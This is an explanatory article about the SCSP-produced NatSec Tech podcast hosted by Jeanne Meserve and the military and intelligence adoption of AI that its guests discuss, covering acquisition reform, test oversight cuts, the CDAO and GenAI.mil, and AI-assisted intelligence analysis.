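# Jeanne Meserve's NatSec Tech interviews on military and intelligence adoption of AI

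## The podcast, its sponsor and its defense guests

*NatSec Tech* is an American interview podcast about technology and national security, hosted by the journalist Jeanne Meserve and produced by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit policy organization in Washington. Its subjects range from fusion power to schoolteaching. A recurring one is how the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025) and the intelligence agencies adopt artificial intelligence. Meserve's guests on that subject, most of whom have a professional stake in it, have included generals, former spies, a drone maker and the head of a large government contractor.

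Apple's listing for *NatSec Tech*, the podcast sponsored by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), gives 2023 as the show's first year. In *NatSec Tech Episode One*, Meserve talked for 26 minutes with Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee who sat on SCSP's board of advisers, about how to connect big national security questions to the American public.

At first SCSP promised an episode every two weeks. The current schedule is the first and third Wednesday of the month, according to the show's feed, Special Competitive Studies Project's *NatSec Tech* (2026). In practice, the schedule varies with SCSP's calendar. In October and early November 2023, SCSP released six episodes in 17 days, none longer than 12 minutes, to promote its report on generative AI (software that produces text, images or code). In the summers of 2024 and 2025 the show went nearly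 weekly because Meserve had recorded interviews live at the AI+ Expo, an exhibition and conference that SCSP runs in Washington. SCSP announced six such recordings for the June 2025 expo.

Episodes usually last about half an hour, and 83 of the 92 that SCSP released between May 2023 and May 2026 run between 21 and 38 minutes. The longest, episode 75, is a 45-minute interview with SCSP's chair, Eric Schmidt. The show moved from audio to video, on YouTube and Spotify, with episode 100 on April 15, 2026, though SCSP had tried a five-part video series in late 2023.

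Meserve spent most of her career in television news, first at ABC News and then at CNN, where she anchored programs and later covered homeland security. Many viewers remember her telephone report from flooded New Orleans on the night Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. She knows the security agencies as a reporter, but on *NatSec Tech* she interviews guests on behalf of an organization that has a position on most of the subjects she asks about.

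### What SCSP is and what it wants

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created in 2018. Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Ylli Bajraktari ran its staff. When the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded SCSP to continue its work and supported it with his own philanthropic money. He remains SCSP's chair, and Bajraktari is its president and chief executive.

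The organization's central belief is that the United States is in a technological contest with China that it could lose, and that AI will do much to decide the outcome. Its proposed remedies mostly concern government. In an interview that Lawfare published, three SCSP staff members discussed research partnerships between the state and private companies, the long decline of government-backed research, and a plan to upgrade American institutions with the help of AI. Bajraktari has also made the military case on other podcasts, including an interview listed by George Mason University on how AI is changing the battlefield and what is at stake if America loses the AI race to China. In June 2024 he appeared on SCSP's own show to present its latest report, whose title ends in "Mid-Decade Opportunities for Strategic Victory" (Special Competitive Studies Project, *Episode 46*, 2024).

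From this starting point, the case for faster military use of AI looks almost self-evident, but it rests on the assumption that speed confers an advantage. A force that rushes unreliable software to its units could end up worse off than a slower rival. Whether the Pentagon lacks speed more than reliability is a factual question, and a sponsor that describes the whole matter as a race already leans toward speed.

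Schmidt also has a financial stake in military adoption of AI. Forbes reported in January 2024 that he was behind White Stork, a startup developing AI-guided attack drones. In July 2025 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announced that Swift Beat, a drone company Schmidt leads, had agreed to supply Ukraine with a very large number of drones. The Pentagon would be a far bigger customer than Ukraine for any drone company if it bought cheap drones quickly, a prospect that several *NatSec Tech* episodes discuss. Listeners therefore have a reason to want Schmidt's connection disclosed when drones come up, though none of this is evidence that he picks the guests or steers the questions.

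SCSP has ties to other technology companies. It runs a task force on AI and the future of work with the chipmaker Nvidia. Josh Parker, a member of Nvidia's staff, appeared in episode 64, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a member of the task force, was the guest in episode 98.

### Acquisition, fielding and adoption

People who complain that the Pentagon is slow with AI may mean that it is slow at acquisition, fielding or adoption. *Acquisition* is the process by which the Pentagon decides what it needs, funds it, has it built, tests it and buys it. *Fielding* is giving the system to the units that will use it. *Adoption* is regular use in the organization's daily work.

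Suppose the Army wants software that translates and summarizes captured documents. In the acquisition stage, which may take years, officials write down what the software must do, hold a competition, test the winner and pay for 5,000 licenses. Technicians then install it on an intelligence unit's computers, which is called fielding. Six months later the unit's analysts are still translating by hand, so the Army has not adopted the software. It cannot open the scanned files they mostly work with, nobody has trained them, and their commander does not trust a summary that no person has checked.

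People can also adopt AI that no one has acquired or fielded, as when an officer drafts memos with a free chatbot on a private phone, possibly breaking a security rule.

Each stage needs a different measure, and a good result at one stage can hide a failure at the next. Contract spending measures acquisition, and the number of installed copies measures fielding. Measuring adoption requires knowing who used the tool, how often, and whether the work improved. Vendors can usually supply the first two figures, but evidence of adoption, which is what matters to taxpayers, is harder to get.

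The stages also call for different reforms. Halving the time it takes to sign a contract, for example, would not help the analysts who translate by hand. In episode 94, Steve Blank, a Stanford lecturer and veteran of Silicon Valley startups, discussed acquisition, specifically the Pentagon's plan to overhaul how it buys things. The phrase "Delivering Tech Solutions Rapidly to the Warfighters" in the title of episode 83 refers to fielding. In episode 50, Felipe Millon of OpenAI discussed the adoption of the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, in the public sector.

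### The guests and what they stand to gain

Serving Pentagon officials are the rarest kind of defense guest, appearing in only two of the 92 episodes from May 2023 to May 2026. In December 2023 Meserve spoke with two lieutenant colonels from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which works to expand the Pentagon's use of data and AI. In January 2025 she spoke with Stefanie Tompkins, the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research. Such officials do not profit personally from a sale, but their offices gain budget and authority when the rest of the Pentagon adopts what they promote. An officer in uniform also has little freedom to criticize superiors on a podcast. Unlike the other guests, though, these officials will have to answer for a tool that fails.

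Former officials are much more common. Jack Shanahan and Michael Groen, two generals who had led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a forerunner of the CDAO, appeared together in episode 18. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Sir Alex Younger, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, followed in late 2023. Retirement lets such people speak freely, but it also lets them take paid positions. Paul Nakasone, who had led the National Security Agency, had been on OpenAI's board for several months when he appeared in October 2024. Pete Newell once ran the Army's Rapid Equipping Force, which bought urgently needed gear for soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan. By episode 102 he was chief executive of BMNT, a consulting firm that advises government bodies on innovation. He has seen institutional inertia more closely than most people, and his complaint about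 it may well be right, but his firm also sells help with the problem.

Contractors and vendors stand to gain revenue. Horacio Rozanski, the chief executive of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, has been a guest twice. Other guests include Ryan Gury of the drone maker PDW, Rob Geckle of Airbus's American defense business and Will Marshall of the satellite company Planet Labs. Their interests differ in some ways. A young drone company needs orders before its cash runs out, so it wants quick purchases in large numbers. An established contractor has the lawyers to handle a slow system and can wait for orders, and the delays keep out some of its competitors. It is therefore worth asking which rules a company wants removed when its executive calls for speed.

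Steve Bowsher, chief executive of In-Q-Tel, is the clearest investor among the defense guests. In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit investment firm founded with CIA backing in 1999, and in episode 86 he explained how it finds and funds commercial technology for government customers. An ordinary venture fund profits when a portfolio company wins a large contract and rises in value. In-Q-Tel has no shareholders to pay, but it also needs agencies to adopt the technology it funds, because that is its purpose.

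SCSP's own staff do much of the talking about intelligence work. Chip Usher discussed generative AI in the intelligence agencies in episode 29 and returned with a colleague, Tara McLaughlin, in episode 39 to discuss an analyst's working day with AI tools. Nandita Balakrishnan, SCSP's director of intelligence, presented a report on forecasting geopolitical risks with AI in episode 76, alongside a co-author from Britain's Alan Turing Institute. No serving intelligence official appears in any of the 92 episodes. The staff members have nothing to sell, but they gain influence, which is how donors and rivals judge a policy organization. In these episodes, Meserve is interviewing colleagues about SCSP's own publications.

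Greg Little's career shows how hard it can be to keep these groups apart. He had worked for the buyer, as a deputy head of the CDAO. When Meserve interviewed him at the AI+ Expo in June 2025 (episode 79), the Special Competitive Studies Project introduced him as a senior counselor at Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the Pentagon. They discussed the weakness of American shipbuilding next to China's, and Palantir markets its software to shipbuilders too. Moves like his are legal, within limits, and common in Washington. They can be useful, because a person who has tried to get software into use inside the Pentagon knows things about failed adoption that a career salesman does not. But the move changes which conclusions are convenient. An official can decide that the department should build a tool itself, wait or buy nothing, but a counselor to a software company will rarely think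 those are the best options.

A few guests fall outside this pattern. Blank, who has appeared twice, teaches at a university and co-founded a center there for national security innovation, though he has long advocated bringing startup methods into government. Liz O'Sullivan, the guest on episode 12 in May 2023, had left the AI company Clarifai over its military work. Hers is the only one of the 92 episodes with a title about the risks and ethics of AI in warfare. The descriptions of the other defense episodes deal mostly with how to go faster or what rivals are doing, so for most of three years the podcast offered listeners little argument for going slower.

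### What record the interviews leave

The full record of each interview is the audio and, since April 2026, the video. The Special Competitive Studies Project's episode pages typically have an audio player and a short description but no transcript. The podcast app Metacast advertises transcripts of every *NatSec Tech* episode to people who install it. Automatic transcripts like these can help to find a passage, but it is safer to check the wording against the recording before quoting.

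The descriptions in the Special Competitive Studies Project feed vary a good deal in what they offer. Until the summer of 2025 most are a sentence or two that name the guest and the topic. Six are blank or carry only a notice about something else. From episode 86, in September 2025, they usually grow to a paragraph and often include a claim or two of the guest's. The record is thus at its thinnest for the guests whose views would be most worth having. The entry for the two CDAO officers promises "a conversation about the future of AI at the Pentagon" and stops there, and the one for Tompkins gives nothing beyond the title. (Older episodes also carry two numbers. The one in the title is the safer guide, because the feed's internal count runs one lower up to episode 85.)

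According to the description, Newell holds that inertia inside the military is a bigger obstacle than technology. His reasoning, examples and any concessions are in the audio. Little, according to the description, compared American and Chinese shipbuilding and found the United States behind. The description includes no view of his on the CDAO or on why the Pentagon's AI tools go unused. Where a guest has also written a paper, as the retired generals Clint Hinote and Mick Ryan had before episode 41, the paper contains the full argument but not the guest's answers to Meserve's questions.

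Almost nothing of Meserve's side of the conversation appears in writing. The description of episode 102 opens by asking whether the Pentagon is "just buying the wrong things faster", and credits the question to the show as a whole. SCSP wrote these descriptions to attract listeners and had little reason to include follow-up questions or awkward answers. Only the 27-minute recording can show whether Meserve asked Little what Palantir stood to gain.

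## Acquisition reform and the speed of fielding

The guests who talk to Meserve about military buying mostly want it to go faster because an ordinary purchase takes so long. A military service first writes a requirement, a formal statement of what the new system must do, and seeks approval for it. It then asks for money in the president's budget, which Congress has to pass. Officials hold a competition and sign a contract, testers try out what the contractor builds, and the service hands the system to its units.

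Each step in the acquisition process adds its own delay. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025 that approving requirement documents alone took 300 days, according to Wichita Liberty's *Pentagon Transformation*, an AI-assisted summary of his speech. The services draw up each budget request more than a year before the money arrives, so an idea that misses one cycle waits for the next.

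The XM30, an armored vehicle that the Army wants for its infantry, shows how long fielding can take. The Army started the program in 2018 on the *middle tier of acquisition*, which skips some of the traditional steps for programs that can produce a working prototype or field a system within five years. It scrapped one competition and began another before first committing money in 2021. In June 2023 it gave two companies contracts for detailed designs and prototypes, and at that point it expected to equip the first unit near the end of the decade. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in its yearly *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Army listed the vehicle's critical technologies, the new and risky parts on which the rest depends, only in the past year or so and judged several of them immature.

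GAO puts the expected time from program start to first usable capability at just over 12 years across the Pentagon's major programs. A capability counts as usable once some units have the system in a minimal form and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programs that had reached that point took 11 years on average, and 17 that had not expected to need about 12.4. The real wait is probably longer, because the average leaves out six programs that have yet to set a new date, most of them because of long delays. A program that took 12 years and delivered at the end of 2026 would have started in 2014, eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

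However, these are the department's most expensive programs, including submarines and nuclear missiles, so the 12-year figure is a poor guide to how long an office needs to buy software that summarizes documents. In March 2025, Hegseth told the department to prefer a separate pathway for the software inside weapons, with shorter requirement documents and regular agreements with users. Guests who want AI tools to reach analysts sooner have a real complaint, but they need different figures to support it.

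### Steve Blank and the 2025 reform

Blank, the Stanford lecturer, criticized the acquisition system long before anyone in charge of it agreed with him. In Acquisition Talk's *Revamping the way we think about defense with Steve Blank* (2020), he argued that the Pentagon's own requirements had hurt American defense at least as much as China could have. He appeared on episode 58 of *NatSec Tech* in September 2024. That same month, in The CyberWire's *Steve Blank, national security, and the dilemma of technology disruption* (2024), he described a mismatch between a government that once dominated advanced technology and a commercial market that has since overtaken it. One example in that conversation was software for breaking into phones, which an agency may spend money to develop when it could buy it.

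By the time Meserve interviewed him again in January 2026, the Pentagon had adopted much of his program. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project, Episode 94 covers the move from requirements to problem-solving, managing weapons in portfolios, and the difficulty of bringing Silicon Valley methods into an organization of three million people.

An invented example illustrates the first of those changes. Under the old approach, the Army might specify a drone that flies 40 kilometers, weighs less than two kilograms and carries a particular radio. Companies compete to meet the specification, even if enemy jamming has made that radio useless by the time they deliver. Under the new approach, the Army would describe the problem, which is that a platoon cannot see over the next ridge while the enemy jams its signals. Companies would propose solutions, soldiers would try several, and the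 Army would buy more of whatever worked.

Hegseth announced the reform at the National War College on November 7, 2025. The Department of War issued a strategy and three memorandums, one each on buying, joint requirements and arms sales to allies. According to Covington (2025), a law firm with defense clients, the main memorandum renamed the Defense Acquisition System the Warfighting Acquisition System and put it on a "wartime footing". Hegseth had also ended the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which the department used to validate requirements. Breaking Defense reported that the department might score its new portfolios partly on how much commercial technology they contain.

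Much depends on a new kind of official, the portfolio acquisition executive. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promises these executives the authority to direct program outcomes, move money and adjust a system's features. For example, an executive who runs air defense and has a radar that is two years late could accept a shorter range and field the radar now, or shift some of its money to a jammer that already works. Under the old system, a manager ran a single program with a fixed requirement and budget, and had to persuade several other offices before changing either.

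Blank was delighted with the proposals. In November 2025 he told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that they had "very few holes", though he added that reformers had been asking for all of these changes for a decade. Under the new rules, as he described them, officials must buy a commercial product as it is if they can, modify one if they cannot, and commission a bespoke product only if neither option works. He also welcomed putting a single executive in charge of requirements, testing, contracts and maintenance, which separate offices had handled.

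Blank predicted "six months or a year of chaos and confusion", because the Pentagon would have to retrain its instructors before they could retrain everyone who had built a career on the old paperwork. He expected sabotage from officials who lost authority or staff, and heavy lobbying by the largest contractors. He thought startups and their investors now had enough money to lobby back, and that this would protect the reform from a later administration. If Blank is right, the reform's survival depends on which group of sellers spends more on lobbying.

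Congress has backed the changes in law, which is a firmer basis than a memorandum. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 supports portfolio management and buying commercial products, and it requires the secretary to ensure that the system puts users' needs first.

### Progress by late 2026

A year later, the services had reorganized some offices but were still writing the rules. According to Eglin Air Force Base's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing*, the Air Force made the heads of five existing program offices its first portfolio executives, covering areas such as fighters, propulsion and weapons. The Army set out to merge its program offices, a dozen by Blank's count, into six.

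GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, gives the fullest account of what these executives can actually do. GAO compared each service's planned policies with the way leading companies manage their products. The plans did well on consulting stakeholders but fell short on developing systems in repeated small steps and, more seriously, on empowering portfolio managers to make trade-offs. GAO attributed this partly to the services' hesitancy to hand over that much power and partly to the difficulty of integrating requirements, funding and buying, which separate organizations had always run.

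So the least settled part of the reform is the authority in the invented radar case, which distinguishes a portfolio executive from an old program head with a new title. Funding and staffing are also obstacles. Congress still approves most of the money program by program. Most of the programs that GAO surveyed for its annual assessment reported workforce problems, and most had not replaced the acquisition staff they had lost. The year of confusion that Blank described has passed, but the services are still finalizing the policies that were supposed to end it.

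Schwartz (2026), an acquisition fellow at an association of government contractors, had given a reason for caution in February, pointing out that the Pentagon had already tried several of the strategy's ideas, including portfolio management and longer terms for program managers. He added that others, such as buying commercial products, were official policy before the reform. That policy has evidently not been enough to make officials buy commercial products.

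### What causes the delay

Together, the interviews make a case for fielding technology faster. Useful technology now changes in weeks, but the Pentagon takes years to buy it. Rules and habits cause most of the delay, so the department can shorten it by changing them, and it loses more by waiting than by hurrying.

In episode 96, recorded at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, André Loesekrug-Pietri, who chairs a European technology initiative called JEDI, cited Ukraine as a model for acquisition because its forces obtain new equipment in days and weeks. That pace is realistic for some things, but no reform will make submarine hulls change that fast. Drone software does change that fast, and a commercial AI model may be out of date within months.

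The guests disagree about what causes the delay. Blank mostly blames the design of the system: rigid requirements, separate offices, and a budget process that Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, introduced as defense secretary in 1962. Newell, whose Army unit sent early drones to Iraq and the Switchblade attack drone to Afghanistan, blames inertia. If Newell is right, new rules will help less than Blank hopes, because the people who apply them will keep their old habits. Blank partly agrees. In *How Saboteurs Threaten Innovation*, he describes officials who protect their own program, or the interests of an established supplier, at the expense of the whole organization.

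The description of Newell's episode opens with the worry that a faster Pentagon could still buy the wrong things. Newell calls today's drones "IEDs that fly", after the improvised bombs that insurgents planted along roads in Iraq and Afghanistan. Insurgents kept changing those bombs, so a defense against last year's version is the wrong purchase even if officials bought it within a week. Fast feedback between the soldiers who meet a new threat and the office that pays for an answer would help, and the reform's promise to start from problems is at least aimed at that.

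Loesekrug-Pietri criticizes leaders for "innovation theater", which means talking about technological progress while the organization works as it always has. Blank had raised the same worry in Acquisition Talk about defense accelerators, programs that coach startups and present them to officials. An accelerator can hold an impressive demonstration day that doesn't lead to any purchases.

The Defense Innovation Unit is the Pentagon's best-known attempt to get past that stage. The department opened it in Silicon Valley in 2015 to reach companies that had never sold to the military. Its staff publish a short description of a problem, hear pitches, and pay for prototypes under agreements exempt from many of the usual contracting rules. Christopher Kirchhoff, who helped build the unit, discussed the Pentagon and Silicon Valley with Meserve in episode 53. *Unit X* (2024), his book with Raj Shah,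 describes Air Force planners in Qatar who scheduled refueling flights on a whiteboard until a small team built them an app within months. Because the engineering was not the hard part, the example is good evidence for the view that process is to blame for delays.

A quick prototype still needs a buyer. The Belfer Center at Harvard found that in the federal program that funds research by small businesses, only about 5 percent of companies get from the second phase, in which they develop a prototype, to the third, in which they should find paying customers. It blamed a lack of money for the transition and the absence of an established budget line to fund the product afterward. A faster first contract would only bring these companies to the same funding problem sooner. The center recommends giving the Defense Innovation Unit its own portfolio and funding authority. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth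 instead gave Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, the authority to align the unit with the Pentagon's other innovation offices, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*.

In-Q-Tel, Steve Bowsher's firm, takes a small stake in a startup and often pays the company to adapt its product to an agency's needs. That may keep a young company alive while it waits for an order, but it cannot oblige an agency to place one. Once an agency orders a product, someone must still fit it into government networks and make it run alongside older products, and contract reform does not change that work. Booz Allen does much of it, and its head, Horacio Rozanski, spoke in episode 83 about getting technology to troops rapidly.

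The middle tier of acquisition skips many of the usual steps, so it roughly tests the idea that process is to blame for slow fielding. The results are poor. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that GAO examined entered this faster route with immature technologies, and some ended without anything a unit could use. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years, but it was an easy case because it updates an aircraft that first flew in 1972. Still, the lighter process did not make up for technology that was not ready.

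The acquisition process is still partly to blame. GAO also attributes delay to requirements that officials fix years in advance, and in a June 2026 report it criticized a budget process that makes programs secure long-term funding before anyone knows what the military needs. Blank and GAO agree on much, but they differ over the order of the work. GAO recommends that a program prove its risky parts before entering fast-track acquisition, or develop them separately, and the Pentagon accepted that recommendation in July 2026.

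### What faster fielding costs

The guests' last claim, that the benefits of speed outweigh its drawbacks, has had the least support from evidence. The natural way to test it is to look at what happens to the people who check whether weapons work. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has been the Pentagon's independent authority on that question for more than four decades. It oversees trials under realistic conditions and reports the results, including those that the service seeking the weapon would rather omit.

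On May 27, 2025, five months before announcing the acquisition reform, Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and drop any work that the law did not require. Its authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The list of programs under its oversight shrank from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons besides the cuts. GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff told its auditors that they had more programs than they could handle, or programs in fields they did not know. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

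Oversight is weakest for the weapons programs the Pentagon is trying to field fastest. In *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, Scanlon (2026) reported that a Pentagon oversight office was watching 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts in February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. Some of its staff told GAO they feared the services would choose the middle-tier route to avoid certain tests.

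GAO warns that the cuts could let "undocumented" shortfalls, meaning faults that nobody has recorded, reach units. It does not name a weapon that failed in soldiers' hands because of the cuts, though a year is a short time for such a failure to appear. A smaller test office will also record fewer faults, so a clean record over the next few years would prove less than it once did.

Deadlines can reduce testing even when testing staff are not cut. The Air Force has reduced the planned flight tests of a hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five, with almost no margin left, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026). The reform may add to this pressure, because an executive whose career depends on meeting a deadline will find tests among the easiest things to drop. On a Reagan Foundation panel in December 2025, a speaker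 defending the reform praised the new portfolio executives as officials with the sole responsibility to deliver "on a fixed schedule".

The reformers reasonably reply that delay also puts troops at risk, and that test offices don't report the harm done when a weapon never arrives. GAO itself said in a June 2026 report, quoted by The Cipher Brief, that every month of delay leaves somebody in uniform relying on older, less capable equipment. For example, a radio that works nine times in ten may be much better than one the enemy learned to jam three years ago.

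They can also argue that good testing saves time. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practice of leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly and collect users' opinions throughout. The policies for the two pathways that receive most of the money largely omitted these practices. Testers who join at the start can find faults while they are still cheap to fix, whereas a single large trial at the end tends to reveal them after production has begun. This is a good argument for changing how the Pentagon tests, but the change would require more testers at the beginning of programs, and Hegseth removed most of the office's civilian positions before the reform began.

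How much testing can safely move into the field depends on how much harm a failure would cause. If a document summarizer works poorly, an analyst can read the documents instead, and the vendor can send a corrected version the following week. Errors in software that picks out targets are more serious. It may work well in the desert where its developers collected their images, then mistake a snow-covered bus for a troop carrier in its first winter. The November strategy allows for such differences by letting officials tailor test plans to a program's size and type. The test office that would provide an outside check on their decisions has about half the civilian positions it had before May 2025.

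## AI at work in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the Pentagon office most responsible for getting AI into daily use. The department created it in 2022 by merging units that had developed separately. They included the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the chief data officer and two programs, Maven and Advana (Vincent, 2025, *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale*). Maven, which began in 2017, used software to pick out objects in drone video. Advana was a data platform that the department first built for its comptroller.

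The CDAO reached full operating capability on June 1, 2022. The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Digital Transformation, AI Important in Keeping Battlefield Edge, Leaders Say* lists its duties as leading the department's strategy and policy on data and AI, breaking down barriers to adoption, and building digital infrastructure for the rest of the department.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) never had the money to equip the whole Pentagon. In CSIS's *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank, the interviewer put the office's research request for fiscal 2025 at around $650 million, in a department that spends more than $800 billion. Radha Plumb, the CDAO's second chief, described its spending on shared tools as seed money. The office would pay for one kind of use, show that it worked, and then ask the military services,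 which hold most of the money, to share the cost of expanding it. One of those tools, SUNet, lets a company try its software on the Pentagon's non-classified data in a controlled setting. The interviewer, who had worked in the department, recalled how hard it was to get outside algorithms any access to that data.

### The 2025 move and GenAI.mil

In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The office had reported to the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking official. Some analysts warned that the move could sideline the department's AI work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Their concern is understandable because an under secretary has much less power over the Army and the Navy than a deputy secretary, who can order them to hand over their data.

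Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy chief, told Federal News Network that the opposite had happened. He said the office could concentrate on delivering tools because it no longer had to run its own business staff, and that the move had, if anything, made AI "more prominent". Mapes works under Michael and was unlikely to publicly call the move a mistake, but he could cite a result.

The Pentagon can field software very quickly when it already exists. On December 8, 2025, Michael told reporters that he wanted to give some or all of the Pentagon's three million users access to AI tools within days or weeks. That month Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a website where department personnel can use commercial AI models, starting with a government version of Google's Gemini. According to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in January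 2026 that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would be added within weeks.

It is harder to say how much of that speed came from the reorganization. Michael noted that AI was far less available commercially when the CDAO began, and that four large American companies were now investing heavily in it. An office under the deputy secretary might have moved just as fast in that market. The CDAO had also lost many senior leaders and technical staff, which Vincent attributes to the administration's workforce cuts. Michael was setting aside "recruiting Tuesdays", as he called them, to find people for the CDAO and the rest of his directorate.

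In January 2026, Hegseth named Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector, as the CDAO's next chief. SCSP's *AI-Ready Warfighters* (2026) is a talk Stanley gave at an SCSP event in May. The department's new AI strategy gave the office seven "pace-setting projects". GenAI.mil was the first to go into use. Another, Agent Network, is meant to put AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) into command systems. Ender's Foundry is for simulation and testing, and Enterprise Agents is for office work.

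Stanley's team must also define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for these projects and report on them at least monthly. These metrics measure fielding rather than adoption, so the department could score well even if most of its staff opened GenAI.mil once and went back to their old habits.

In the same speech, Hegseth said that barriers in testing, data sharing and contracting, among other areas, slow AI down. He set up a "barrier removal SWAT team" with authority to waive any requirement that is not in law. He also redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" systems that the department uses securely and lawfully. Plumb's CDAO had built a toolkit for checking whether an application met the department's earlier principles. The department needs a similar toolkit for the new definition, because it cannot know whether a system is truthful without testing it.

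Mapes said that none of the department's AI tools would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order". Advana had collected so many users and tools that he could not say all of them served the whole department, so the Pentagon split it into three programs and renamed it the War Data Platform. Hegseth ordered the services to send the CDAO catalogs of their data within 30 days. The catalogs are a start, but someone will still have to reconcile databases that record the same truck under different names.

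### What the CDAO expected in 2023 and 2024

Lieutenant Colonels John Desarro and Pedro Ortiz of the CDAO spoke to Meserve for episode 36 in December 2023, two years before GenAI.mil launched. The episode's one-line description contains no predictions to check now. Three months later, two other CDAO leaders, including Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, covered similar ground at a CSIS event with a public transcript, *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024).

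Plumb's account from July 2024 is the better test because it describes what the office was counting on. She expected the new ideas to come from private companies, and GenAI.mil runs on their models. She thought the CDAO should supply shared platforms and leave the choice of applications to people closer to the users. GenAI.mil partly fits that view because it gives everyone a general tool and lets them find their own uses, but leadership set the seven projects. Plumb also put usable data first among the things government had to provide, and almost two years later Mapes was still describing that as work to be done.

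### Human-machine teaming and the analyst's day

Intelligence is one of three categories of use in Michael's plan for AI. He said the government collects more data from satellites and other sources than its people can examine, and that a computer could probably get through the rest. SCSP favors human-machine teaming, in which software and a person each do part of a task and the person can check the result.

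Meserve devoted two episodes to the subject in early 2024. Episode 38 brought together members of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and RUSI, a British defense think tank. In episode 39, Chip Usher and Tara McLaughlin of SCSP discussed how AI could affect the intelligence agencies. Usher had spent 32 years at the CIA, according to The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging Tech in the Intelligence Community*. SCSP's episode descriptions give the topics of both conversations but none of the arguments.

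SCSP is more forthcoming in its written work. It held workshops in Washington and Canberra with an Australian think tank and published the results as *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024). In announcing the report, SCSP argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had shown the potential to revolutionize all-source analysis, in which an analyst weighs everything from intercepted messages to newspapers. The report recommends that agencies recruit skilled people and retrain their current staff. It also proposes that the United States and Australia exchange AI test results and try the tools together on a shared cloud for classified data.

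Episode 39 shares its title with an essay by SCSP's intelligence team, "A Day in the Life of an AI-Augmented Analyst", which Usher also discussed on another SCSP podcast, *Memos to the President*. The day described below is invented to show where the checks occur.

An analyst follows the navy of a mid-sized country. Overnight, software has translated 3,000 new items and ranked them by importance. She reads the top 40, then opens a few dozen that the software ranked low, because a ranking that puts the one message she needs near the bottom will look normal. By mid-morning she has a machine-written summary that cites three sources reporting a submarine's return to port. She opens the originals and finds that two of them repeat the third, so she has only one source.

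After lunch she asks the software for a draft and for the best argument against her own view, and has both within a minute. She decides herself how confident to sound. She remembers that the same source was wrong about a submarine last spring, and she will have to defend the paper to a policymaker. Before it goes out, she marks the passages the software wrote.

If the software saves an analyst three hours of reading and the checks take two, she gains an hour. Skipping the checks would save her all three, and probably nobody would notice until a paper turned out to be wrong. Much of the case for human-machine teaming depends on whether analysts still do the checks when they are busy.

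*Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), published in the CIA's own journal, warns that an analyst who is short of time may accept machine-written content uncritically and become "an arbiter of synthetic cognition" instead of working out the meaning herself. According to the article, current rules don't explain how agencies can validate a machine's judgment, audit its influence or keep analysts' skills from decaying. It recommends that agencies require a clear separation between AI and human contributions. That would help a reviewer, though labeling a paragraph as machine-written doesn't show that anybody opened its sources.

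The loss of skill may be the harder problem, because analysts need that skill to check the AI's work. The analyst in the example caught the repeated report because she has read thousands of raw reports, and a successor who has read mostly summaries might miss it.

Two years earlier, CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from a security research center at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, warned that agencies without AI risk "drowning in data". It added that questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply to AI systems as much as to traditional sources. So an agency has to keep a record of when its software was right, as it might for an informant.

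### Morell, Younger and the future of spying

Michael Morell, formerly of the CIA, discussed the agency's use of emerging technologies in episode 31, and Sir Alex Younger, formerly of MI6, discussed the future of spying in episode 34. The episode descriptions don't include what either man argued. Neither was quite an outsider, since *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024) lists both as senior advisors to an SCSP report that came out a few months later.

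On the question Younger was there to discuss, a later article in the CIA's journal, *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), argues that AI will make human spying more important. As fabricated documents and recordings become easier to make, agencies will depend more on sources whose reliability an officer has tested over years. AI will also make electronic communications less secure, so officers may go back to dead drops, where one person leaves a package for another to collect, and brush passes, where two people exchange something as they walk past each other.

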